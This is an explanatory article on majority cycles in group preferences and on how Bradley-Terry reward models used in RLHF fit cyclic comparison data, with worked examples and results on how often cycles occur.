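# Whether language models can represent cyclic and intransitive group preferences

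## Majority cycles and how language models learn from comparisons

A majority cycle is a set of three or more options in which every option loses to another one in the set when people vote on them two at a time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the discovery in 1785, but most scholars overlooked it until the twentieth century. It now matters to people who build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant relies on votes in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training usually reduces these votes to one score per answer. Such scores cannot represent a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must also score higher than C.

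Three voters are enough to make a cycle among options A, B and C. One voter ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The ABC and CAB voters prefer A to B, the ABC and BCA voters prefer B to C, and the BCA and CAB voters prefer C to A, so each comparison is decided two to one. These majority preferences are intransitive because A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C. Whichever option the group adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

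Each voter in the example has a consistent ranking, and only the majority's preferences form a cycle. Those preferences are *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Condorcet thought that a single voter with cyclic preferences held an inconsistent opinion, which a voting method should ignore. That solution doesn't work for the majority's cycle, because no individual voter is inconsistent.

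Long before Condorcet, Ramon Llull, a Catalan mathematician and missionary who died around 1315, wanted religious communities to elect their leaders by comparing every pair of candidates and counting each one's wins. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, describes the later history as a series of discoveries that people lost and later made again. In 1770 the military engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Sciences that voters rank all the candidates and that points for rank decide the result. Condorcet, the Academy's secretary and Borda's enemy, eventually printed the paper to rebut it. His own 1785 book contains the paradox but is mostly about juries, and its remedy for cycles is so obscure that, by McLean's account, nobody explained it plausibly until 1988. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered the paradox in the 1870s and introduced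 the word "cycle". He probably did so unaided, because when the economist Duncan Black visited Dodgson's Oxford college in the late 1940s, the library's copy of the volume with Borda's paper still had its pages uncut. Black and Kenneth Arrow then founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a group decision.

### A group of twenty

The three-voter case is too symmetrical to make a good test. Swap the labels round and nothing changes, so no rule could have a reason to pick one option over another. A lopsided group is more useful. Suppose that 20 people rank three answers a chatbot might give to the same request. Voting theorists call the full list of their rankings a *profile*:

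| People | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | A, C, B | yes | no | no |
| Total in favour | | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) |

A beats B by a wide margin, B beats C by a smaller but comfortable one, and C narrowly beats A. An option that beats every other option by majority is a *Condorcet winner*, and this profile has none. The nearest substitute is the *Smith set*, the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside the set by majority. Here it contains all three answers. If a fourth answer were added and all 20 people ranked it last, the Smith set would not change, so a rule that always chooses from the Smith set would at least avoid that answer.

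A Condorcet winner can exist even when some of the other options form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) construct a case with four responses in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Three of the responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats those three with 53%, 52% and 51%. The Smith set therefore contains only the fourth response. The cycle doesn't affect which response should win, but it does matter for ranking all four.

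Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair ties, any set of responses with a cycle also contains a cycle of three. Nearly every test therefore counts triples and does not treat longer cycles separately. In a cycle of four or more, A beats B, B beats C, and so on back to A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, removing B leaves a cycle with one fewer member. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

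There is a limit to how strong a cycle can be when everyone in the group is consistent. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would itself be circular. The shares of people who agree with each statement can therefore add up to at most 200%. The total is exactly 200% in the three-voter example, where each majority is two thirds. It is 195% for the 20 people, because the ACB voter agrees with only one of the statements. Disagreement among consistent people cannot by itself produce a total above 200%.

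The usual training methods assume a stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Those rates are 80% and 60% in the profile, so at least 80% of the group should put A above C, but only 45% do. A group can also violate this condition without a cycle. If 70% had put A above C, the majorities would rank the options A, B, C, but the condition would still fail. Evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't by itself show that their majorities cycle.

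Some theorists would call the cycle in this profile a distraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donald Saari's argument that equal numbers of ABC, BCA and CAB voters form a symmetrical block, so their opinions should cancel. Removing four of each from the 20 leaves four ABC voters, three CAB and one ACB. All eight put A above B, and five put A above C, so A wins outright. One objection is that this drops twelve people from the count, and 11 of the original 20 still prefer C to A. Balinski and Laraki proved that a method which always elects a Condorcet winner cannot also cancel such blocks, so no rule can satisfy both sides. The dispute matters for language models because anyone who trains one with a method that needs a single order has to take a side, even if unknowingly.

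### Where circular data come from

The example of the 20 people shows one source of intransitive data, disagreement between people. Many methods for training on comparisons do not model this disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption that annotators, the people who label the pairs, are interchangeable and that their conflicting labels are noisy observations of one underlying truth. Checking this assumption requires data in which several identifiable people judge the same pairs, and such data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons with two labels from each group on every pair. The same analysis was impossible on two other well-known datasets, because no two people rate the same item in PRISM, and HelpSteer2 provides only averaged scores,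 with no record of who gave them.

Conflict between criteria can also produce a cycle, even with only one annotator. Suppose A is more helpful than B, B is more honest than C, and C follows the instructions better than A. An annotator who judges each pair by whatever difference stands out will produce a cycle without misjudging any pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on four dimensions. It picks three responses that each win on a different dimension. Every comparison in the resulting data goes entirely one way, so the three shares add up to 300%, far more than any group of consistent rankers could produce. The data is a fair test of whether a model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't realistically reflect the preferences of a divided public.

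Majority cycles can also arise when criteria are treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this with published results of language models on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, using three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length, to rank the models. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a majority cycle among three models. This is a weak test, because one cycle among many combinations is enough to count a subject, but it does show how weakly the criteria are related. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotation protocols tend to leave the choice of criteria open, especially when the annotators are experts and the organisers feel it is not their place to prescribe.

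Noise is one source of cycles, and it is probably hard to avoid. If three answers are equally good and a tired annotator in effect tosses a coin on each pair, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic, so a quarter of such triples appear cyclic even though the underlying preferences are not. When one answer is slightly better than the others, collecting more labels makes these false cycles increasingly rare.

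Collecting more labels does not remove bias in a single judge. Suppose a judge favours whichever answer appears first, and three answers are close in quality. If it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and repeating the comparisons will produce the same cycle. Only showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias. This problem has become more pressing because developers now use language models as judges in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports circular verdicts in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates alone do not distinguish bias from noise.

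*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' ratings of AI-generated graphics, proposes using the cycle rate to tell these sources of cycles apart. Raters who share one weak order and add noise to it should produce fewer cycles than raters who rank at random, while a mixture of factions with firm but unrelated orders should produce more. The test is sound for detecting noise, but it can miss factions. If there are only two, the larger one wins every vote, so the majority follows its order and no cycle can appear, however strongly the two sides disagree.

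How developers treat cycles in preference data depends on what they think causes them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, lists three common causes: near ties between answers that differ only in style, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and conflict between groups of annotators. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This is reasonable for near ties, but when groups conflict, it overrides or discounts some annotators' preferences. The cleaned data will then look more consistent than the preferences of the people who supplied them.

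### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way of training on comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which starts from a model that already writes fluent text. Developers give the model a prompt, a request that a user might type, and have it write two or more responses. Halpern and colleagues stress that the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, and that a few annotators compare only a few of them. A cycle among responses A, B and C can appear in the data only if annotators compare all three pairs.

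An annotator then marks the better response in each pair, or ranks a whole batch, which developers often split into pairs. With enough annotators, developers could estimate the share of the population that prefers one response to another, but many keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This reduces the 20-person profile to three labels that form a cycle, with no distinction between an 80% majority and a 55% one.

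The labels train a *preference model*, which predicts which of two responses people prefer. The usual kind is a *reward model*: it gives every response one number and predicts that the higher number wins. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each item has a hidden strength and wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the two strengths. Writing the strengths as exponentials of a score *r* gives the form that developers use. For a prompt *x* and responses *y* and *y′*,

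$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of about 0.41 means 60%, and a gap of about 1.39 means 80%. Gaps also add up, which prevents the model from representing a cycle. If A leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by 0.41, then A leads C by about 1.8. The model therefore predicts that 86% of people prefer A to C, but only 45% of the group of 20 do. No choice of scores can reproduce all three percentages, because every Bradley–Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

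To find the scores, developers adjust the reward model until the labels in the data are as probable as it can make them. In practice that means minimising, over all labelled pairs with a preferred response *y⁺* and a rejected response *y⁻*, the sum

$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

A pair contributes a lot to the sum when the rejected response has the higher score and very little when the preferred one scores clearly higher. When the labels form a cycle, the procedure still runs without warning and returns a compromise set of scores. With full information, those scores follow each response's *Borda score*, its average rate of winning against a randomly drawn rival.

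The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the *policy*, and write it π. Training looks for the policy with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The expectation over *x* averages across prompts. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward of the model's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually the model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, including any that the reward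 model scored too high by mistake.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of *r*/τ, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, two responses might be equally likely under the reference model and have scores that differ by 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% majority. At τ = 1, the trained policy writes the more popular response four times as often as the other, which matches the split in the group. At τ = 0.1, the ratio is four to the tenth power, or about a million to one, and even a 55% majority becomes odds of more than seven to one. Liu and colleagues remark that τ is typically small in practice, and they analyze the limit as it approaches zero. The reward model's ranking of the responses therefore matters far more than the modest score gaps suggest, and with a majority cycle that ranking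 contradicts at least one majority.

### Three questions about cycles and language models

Researchers study three different questions about cycles in language models, and an answer to one is easy to mistake for an answer to another.

A preference model can represent the 20 people's cycle if some setting of its parameters yields 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for C over A, or at least puts all three above one half. This depends on the form of the model, so a proof can settle it for a given design. A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent the cycle. Some newer designs drop the score and can represent a cycle, but only an experiment can show whether training on real labels produces one.

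Even a preference model that reproduces all three percentages perfectly does not determine which answer the chatbot should give. The chatbot's policy might always choose A, despite the 11 people who prefer C. It might instead spread its answers over all three, as methods that look for a *maximal lottery* do. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats by majority in expectation. Choosing between these policies also requires a value judgement about whether a fixed answer or a weighted draw serves the user better.

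Researchers can test whether a language model's own choices contradict one another without involving a group. They ask the model to choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between C and A, and check whether the choices form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the natural interpretation of such a cycle, which is that the model is muddled, like Condorcet's muddled voter. If a model draws on different competing orders on different occasions, each of them consistent, then pooling its answers can produce a cycle, just as pooling the three voters' rankings does.

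## What a single reward score does with a majority cycle

No set of scores can match a majority cycle, because scores always fall into an order and a cycle has none. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a group's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. This is a weak requirement, since the scores don't have to reproduce the size of any majority or come from a Bradley–Terry model. They prove that, when no pair of responses ties, a reward model can capture the group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no majority cycle.

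A cycle of any length rules out matching scores, because each response in it would have to score higher than itself. Conversely, if a finite set of responses has no cycle, matching scores exist. At least one response is unbeaten, because otherwise moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to a response already visited, completing a cycle. Because no pair ties, the unbeaten response beats all the others. Giving it the highest score and repeating the process with the rest makes every response score higher than all the responses it beats. Liu and colleagues get the same order by inserting responses one at a time into a chain in which each beats the next.

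A model that gives each response one number therefore cannot represent a cycle, even with a larger network or more data. For groups without a cycle, the theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but not that training will find them.

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle. It must agree with at least one, because if it contradicted all three, the reverse ranking would agree with all of them. For the group of 20 people, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each agree with two majorities, and the other three orders agree with only one. A method that maximized the number of majorities it agreed with would produce one of the first three orders. Bradley–Terry training has a different objective, and for this group it produces one of the other three.

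### The fitted scores

To see what training does with a cycle, suppose that developers know the exact share of people who prefer each response to each other one, and that the reward model can give every response any score it likes. Halpern and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores then rank the responses by Borda score. Their argument needs only one derivative. Raising the score of a response *y* raises the model's predicted rate of wins for *y*. If *y* wins more often in the data than the model predicts, a higher score reduces the training loss, and if it wins less often, a lower score does. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every response

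$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

where *z* is a rival drawn at random from the responses that annotators compare. The left side is the Borda score of *y*. The right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for it, which rises with r(*y*) and depends on nothing else about *y*. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

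Developers often add a penalty on large scores to keep them finite. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this adds a term proportional to r(*y*) to the right side. The right side still rises with r(*y*), so the ranking stays the same. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons preceded Bradley and Terry's, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

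In the 20-person profile, A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 45% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.625. C has 0.475 and B has 0.40. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.34 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.27 for B. These are the predictions that follow from them:

| Comparison | Share of the group | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 65% |
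| B over C | 60% | 45% |
| C over A | 55% | 40% |

Every prediction is too low by 15 percentage points. The errors are equal because the model has to match each response's average win rate, so if it underestimates A against B, it must overestimate A against C by the same amount, and so on round the cycle. The error is just large enough to turn two of the three majorities into minorities. The fitted order is A, C, B, which matches the group's preferences only in ranking A above B.

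The order A, B, C would have agreed with two majorities. It would also have matched 37 of the 20 people's 60 pairwise judgements, while the fitted order matches only 33. Whether the fitted order is a mistake depends on whether symmetrical blocks of voters should cancel, as Donald Saari argues they should. Such a block gives every response the same number of wins, so removing it never changes the Borda order. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to complete data gives the Borda order, so anyone who uses one this way in effect accepts Saari's argument.

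There is a reasonable case for Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring breadth of acceptability, meaning that a response does well if many people prefer it to many rivals, even if it narrowly loses one direct contest. A fits that description, with nine first places and only four last places. The usual complaint is that this tendency also rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

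Training the policy then exaggerates the fitted gaps. If the reference model writes the three responses equally often, a policy trained with τ = 1 writes A 45% of the time, C 30% and B 25%. At τ = 0.1 it writes A about 98% of the time. Eleven of the 20 people prefer C to A, but whichever response the policy settled on, a majority would prefer another. Ranking C above B is harder to justify, because 60% of the group prefers B. This error matters if the reference model seldom writes A, since training will then favour C over B.

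In the symmetrical three-voter cycle, each response has a Borda score of one half and all the rewards are equal. The policy that maximises the objective is then the reference model, whatever the value of τ. The reward model predicts 50% for every pair, although two thirds of the voters agree on each one. People who had no preferences and tossed a coin for every pair would produce the same scores, so a developer can't tell from the rewards alone whether a group disagrees strongly or doesn't care.

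### How the choice of comparisons decides the winner

These results assume that annotators compare every pair equally often. Real datasets contain only some of the pairs, and when the majorities form a cycle, which pairs are missing can determine which response wins. If annotators never compare C with A, the fitted Bradley–Terry order is A, B, C. If they never compare A with B, it is B, C, A, even though 80% of the group prefer A to B. If they never compare B with C, it is C, A, B. In each case the two remaining majorities form a chain that the model can fit perfectly, so a good fit does not rule out a cycle.

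Uneven sampling can change the winner even when no pair is missing. The Borda score compares a response with rivals drawn from the distribution that annotators see, so a response scores higher if the ones it beats appear often. Suppose the developers draw both responses in a pair independently, choosing A and C 45% of the time each and B 10% of the time. A's main advantage is over B, which it now meets less often, so C comes first by a small margin. If they draw C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B comes first. Any of the three responses can therefore win, depending on the sampling, even though the 20 people's opinions stay the same.

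Language models tend to produce this sort of imbalance because they often write the same answer in several slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a dataset depends as much on how responses were sampled and filtered as on what people want. Paraphrases are also much harder to remove than exact copies. If the dataset contained five versions of C, and people were evenly split between any two of them, B's average win rate would rise from 40% to 53%, while A would have 51% and each version of C 49%. B would go from last place to first because it beats all five versions of C.

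Procaccia and colleagues prove that ordinary reward fitting is sensitive to such near-duplicates and propose a weighted version that is not. Their method represents responses as points in space, with similar ones close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. Five versions of C would then together get roughly the weight of one response. To test the method, they had language models judge answers to a single prompt, with and without near-duplicates, and trained neural networks on both sets of judgements. The duplicates changed the ordinary scores much more than the weighted ones.

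The weighting doesn't resolve a cycle, though. A response's influence now depends on a judgement about how much of the space it represents, rather than on how often it happens to appear, and that judgement can still affect which of A, B and C wins. Halpern and colleagues note that developers using the method no longer have to detect duplicates but must decide which responses count as close.

### Keeping only the majority's choice

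The common practice of keeping only the majority label for each pair changes the voting rule. A response's average win rate becomes the fraction of its contests that it wins by majority, regardless of the margin. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat.

In the 20-person profile, each response beats one of the other two, so all three get the same reward and A loses the lead it had under Borda. Training leaves the policy the same as the reference model, as it did for the symmetric cycle.

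One advantage of Copeland over Borda is that its top-ranked response always belongs to the Smith set, because every member of that set beats everything outside it and no outsider can win as many contests. But Copeland can be even more sensitive to duplicates. If we add one paraphrase of C that ties with the original, and count a tie as half a win, B has two wins, each version of C has one and a half, and A has one. Two versions of C are therefore enough to put B in front, while Borda required five.

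Developers can also ignore margins by changing the loss while keeping the original labels. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes a *soft Copeland loss*, which levels off once one response scores clearly higher than another, so a lopsided pair has little more influence than a moderately clear one. The loss includes a penalty on large score gaps, because otherwise the best scores could be infinite. For a single pair, the gap that minimises this loss always favours the majority's choice. This cannot hold for all three pairs of a cycle, because no set of scores could produce all three gaps.

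### Missing the majority without a cycle

Standard training can also contradict majorities that do form an order. Liu and colleagues give an example in which five annotators rank three responses. Two rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But everyone prefers X to Y, so X has a Borda score of 0.70 against 0.60 for Z, and a fully optimised policy would always write X. Z would have had the highest reward if the group's percentages had followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

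*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a more realistic kind of reward model, one that cannot give every response an arbitrary score. The model represents each response as a list of numerical features and computes its reward as a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation of a response and training only a final layer. The paper examines whether the fitted ranking meets two conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with every majority, and some choice of weights can produce it, training returns that ranking.

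Bradley–Terry training fails both conditions, and so does training with a wide class of other convex losses. In one counterexample, three responses lie at the points P = (2, 1), Q = (1, 1) and R = (0, 0). A majority prefers responses further in the direction (1, 1), so it ranks them P, Q, R. The minority prefers responses further to the left and ranks them R, Q, P. The best compromise spaces the three scores evenly, which makes the reward depend only on how far to the right a response lies. A fourth response, R′, lies a tiny step to the left of R and a slightly larger step up. The majority prefers R′ to R because the step up outweighs the step left, and the minority prefers it because it is further left. The reward model nevertheless ranks R′ below R, since its score falls as a response moves left.

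The full construction adds near-copies of P and Q as well, so that the new comparisons barely change the best weights. Everyone in the majority has the same ranking, so the group has no cycle, and the reward model could have produced that ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues had already found violations of majority consistency, but those depended on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others. Ge and colleagues' example uses complete rankings from every voter.

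Fitting the reward model to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. In the paper's linear setting, no rule that looks only at which side wins each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality, because such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one. The paper proposes a rule that does not minimise a loss and satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights can place there while keeping every unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. Solving a series of small linear programs gives the ranking.

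None of this helps developers decide how to handle a cycle. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majorities form an order, so any way of handling the 20-person profile satisfies it. A, B and C would tie on majority wins under Ge and colleagues' rule, which would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether developers can avoid these failures without giving up ordinary training. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Pareto optimality is more relevant there than with a crowd of annotators, since three principles agree on a pair of responses much more often than thousands of people do. They attribute the failure to a limit on how far apart training can push the scores. When voters disagree, large score gaps increase the loss, so training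 can't satisfy every comparison by making the scores more extreme. It prioritizes comparisons that are common or involve very different responses, so a unanimous preference between two similar responses, such as R and R′, has little influence.

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for a simple neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. These are worst cases in which the model's size is fixed before the responses are chosen. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the proof constructs a set of *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses on which the polynomial fails, which is 8 responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The results do not show that a large reward model would fail on a given dataset, and a model flexible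 enough to score every response separately would satisfy Pareto optimality, as Borda does.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, then under some further assumptions a reward that is a weighted sum of features satisfies Pareto optimality, even for responses that no annotator has compared. Developers could approximate this by selecting or reweighting comparisons, although real responses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* makes the broader claim that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees", but in the full paper Hollender and Kraiczy show that even with such data, training can fail to return the majority's ranking when one exists.

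## How often majority cycles occur

Three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. In one cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these majorities needs at least two votes, so together they need at least six. No ranking agrees with more than two of the majorities, so the voters must hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the voters, and six more profiles give the reverse cycle, for a total of 12 out of 216.

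Voting theorists call the assumption that every ranking is equally likely *impartial culture*. Under it, more voters make cycles slightly more common. The rate for three options is 8.7% with 101 voters and approaches 8.8% as the number grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives the limit for any number of options as an integral over a normal distribution. For three options the calculation is short. A voter who puts A first or last, as two in three do, judges A against B and A against C the same way, which gives A's two margins a correlation of 1/3. The chance that A wins both contests is then

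$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.304$$

B and C have the same chance, so a Condorcet winner exists about 91.2% of the time, and the remaining 8.8% are cycles.

Adding options has a much larger effect. In simulations with 25 voters, the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner rises from 8.4% with three options to 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that under impartial culture a Condorcet winner always becomes less likely as either options or voters are added. For odd numbers of voters, Kim and Shin (2026) prove both conjectures in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*. They start from a known formula. Suppose each of *m* voters gives every option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score. If an option's scores are *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, voter *i* puts a given rival below it with probability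 *uᵢ*. Let *W*(*u*) be the chance that a majority of voters do so. The rivals' scores are independent, so with *n* options the chance that some option beats all the others is

$$n \int_{(0,1)^m} W(u)^{n-1}\, du$$

For three voters and three options this comes to 17/18, which leaves the same 1/18, or 12 in 216, for cycles.

Liu and colleagues calculate the frequency for three responses differently. They divide a population among the six possible rankings at random, treating every division as equally likely, and find that about 6% of the divisions (exactly one in 16) produce a cycle. They take this as a sign that cycles are not rare even with three responses. But the figure is not based on data about people, and real populations may fall mostly among the divisions that produce no cycle.

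### Many responses and few labellers

Labeling a language model's responses can involve fewer voters and more options than an election, because the model can write any number of responses to a prompt but only a few people will label them. Sauermann (2022) settles this case for impartial culture in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. With three voters and *n* options, the chance of a Condorcet winner is close to 2.78/√*n* when *n* is large. It is about a quarter with 100 options and below 3% with 10,000.

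Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner can be less likely than under impartial culture, which some authors had treated as the worst case. In her example, the options are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts at a random point and ranks them in order round the circle. With three voters and 100 options, a Condorcet winner exists only 3% of the time, and she proves that no other distribution of rankings gives a lower chance. If everyone has the same ranking, there is always a winner. The theory alone therefore allows almost any frequency of cycles, depending on how people's rankings are related.

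Liu and colleagues relax impartial culture by using the *Luce model*, in which some responses can be better than others. Every response has a positive weight. A labeller draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues to the end of the list. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a labeller puts A first with probability 4/7 and B second with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has a probability of 38%. Equal weights give impartial culture. Even moderate differences in quality make cycles much rarer among three labellers:

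| Weights of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 67% | 67% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 16, 4, 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% | 0.3% |

With enough responses, however, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove that for *m* ≥ 3 labellers and *n* responses,

$$P(\text{some majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

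for positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂. The weights must stay between two fixed positive numbers as responses are added, and the constants depend on those bounds and on *m*. If the largest weight is at most nine times the smallest, for example, no response can expect more than 90% support against another.

With three labellers, the exponential comes from splitting the *n* responses into separate groups of three. Each group has at least some minimum chance *p* of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is at most (1 − *p*) to the power *n*/3. Under impartial culture *p* is 1/18, so the chance that 100 responses contain a cycle is at least 84%. This bound is very cautious, because 100 responses form 161,700 overlapping triples, of which nearly 9,000 cycle on average. Each triple still has a 5.6% chance of cycling. The probability in the theorem approaches one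 because the number of triples grows, not because any particular triple becomes more likely to cycle.

Liu and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions and up to logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers, −2/3 for five, and closer to −1 for larger odd numbers. For even numbers it is exactly −1, because a tied contest does not count as a win.

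A rough count explains the exponent for three labellers. A response fails to be the Condorcet winner if some rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If it comes *r*th on each list, about *r*²/*n* rivals rank above it on any given two, so it needs a rank of roughly √*n* or better. The chance that a given response ranks that high on all three lists is about *n* to the power −3/2, so the chance that any of the *n* responses does is about *n* to the power −1/2. Bounded weights change these counts only by constant factors. A Condorcet winner also remains unlikely if a minority of the labellers, such as one in five, have arbitrary rankings that do not follow the Luce model.

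### The panel and the population

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences, but their theorem does not support this if "human preferences" means those of the population the labellers come from. In the Luce model, the first draw of either A or B determines which ranks higher, so the chance that a labeller prefers A is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. Under the theorem's assumptions, a standard reward model can therefore match exactly the share of the population that prefers each option in every pair, and the population's majority preferences contain no cycle.

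The cycles occur only in the panel, the particular *m* people who label the responses. Suppose that one response has a weight of 9 and each of its 1,000 rivals has a weight of 1. In the population, 90% of people prefer this response to any given rival, so it is a clear Condorcet winner. A panel of three will nevertheless prefer a given rival 2.8% of the time, so the response will lose to about 28 of its 1,000 rivals on average. Hiring more labellers would correct these errors. For three responses with weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of 101 would produce a cycle less than 0.1% of the time.

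The theorem is still relevant when the panel is the whole group that matters, such as a committee of five that wants a model to follow its majority decisions. It also shows that developers should expect cycles in small samples of labels even when the public has a consistent order. A population with factions could have real cycles, as the group of 20 does, but a single Luce model does not describe such a population, so the theorem gives no estimate of how common those cycles are.

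A real cycle may do little harm if it occurs among poor responses. With three labellers and 100 responses under impartial culture, a cycle is practically certain, but a Condorcet winner also exists about a quarter of the time. A method that always found that winner would not need to resolve the cycle. For choosing one response, the chance that no Condorcet winner exists is therefore more informative than the chance that there is a cycle somewhere.

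People's rankings also have more in common than either model allows. In Sauermann's example, friends are choosing a holiday rental from a long list. Someone who likes beaches will rank most of the beach houses highly, and some rentals are simply better than others. She expects such a group to have a Condorcet winner much more often than impartial culture predicts. Majorities cannot cycle if the options lie along a single line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. People who disagreed only about how long an answer should be would satisfy this condition.

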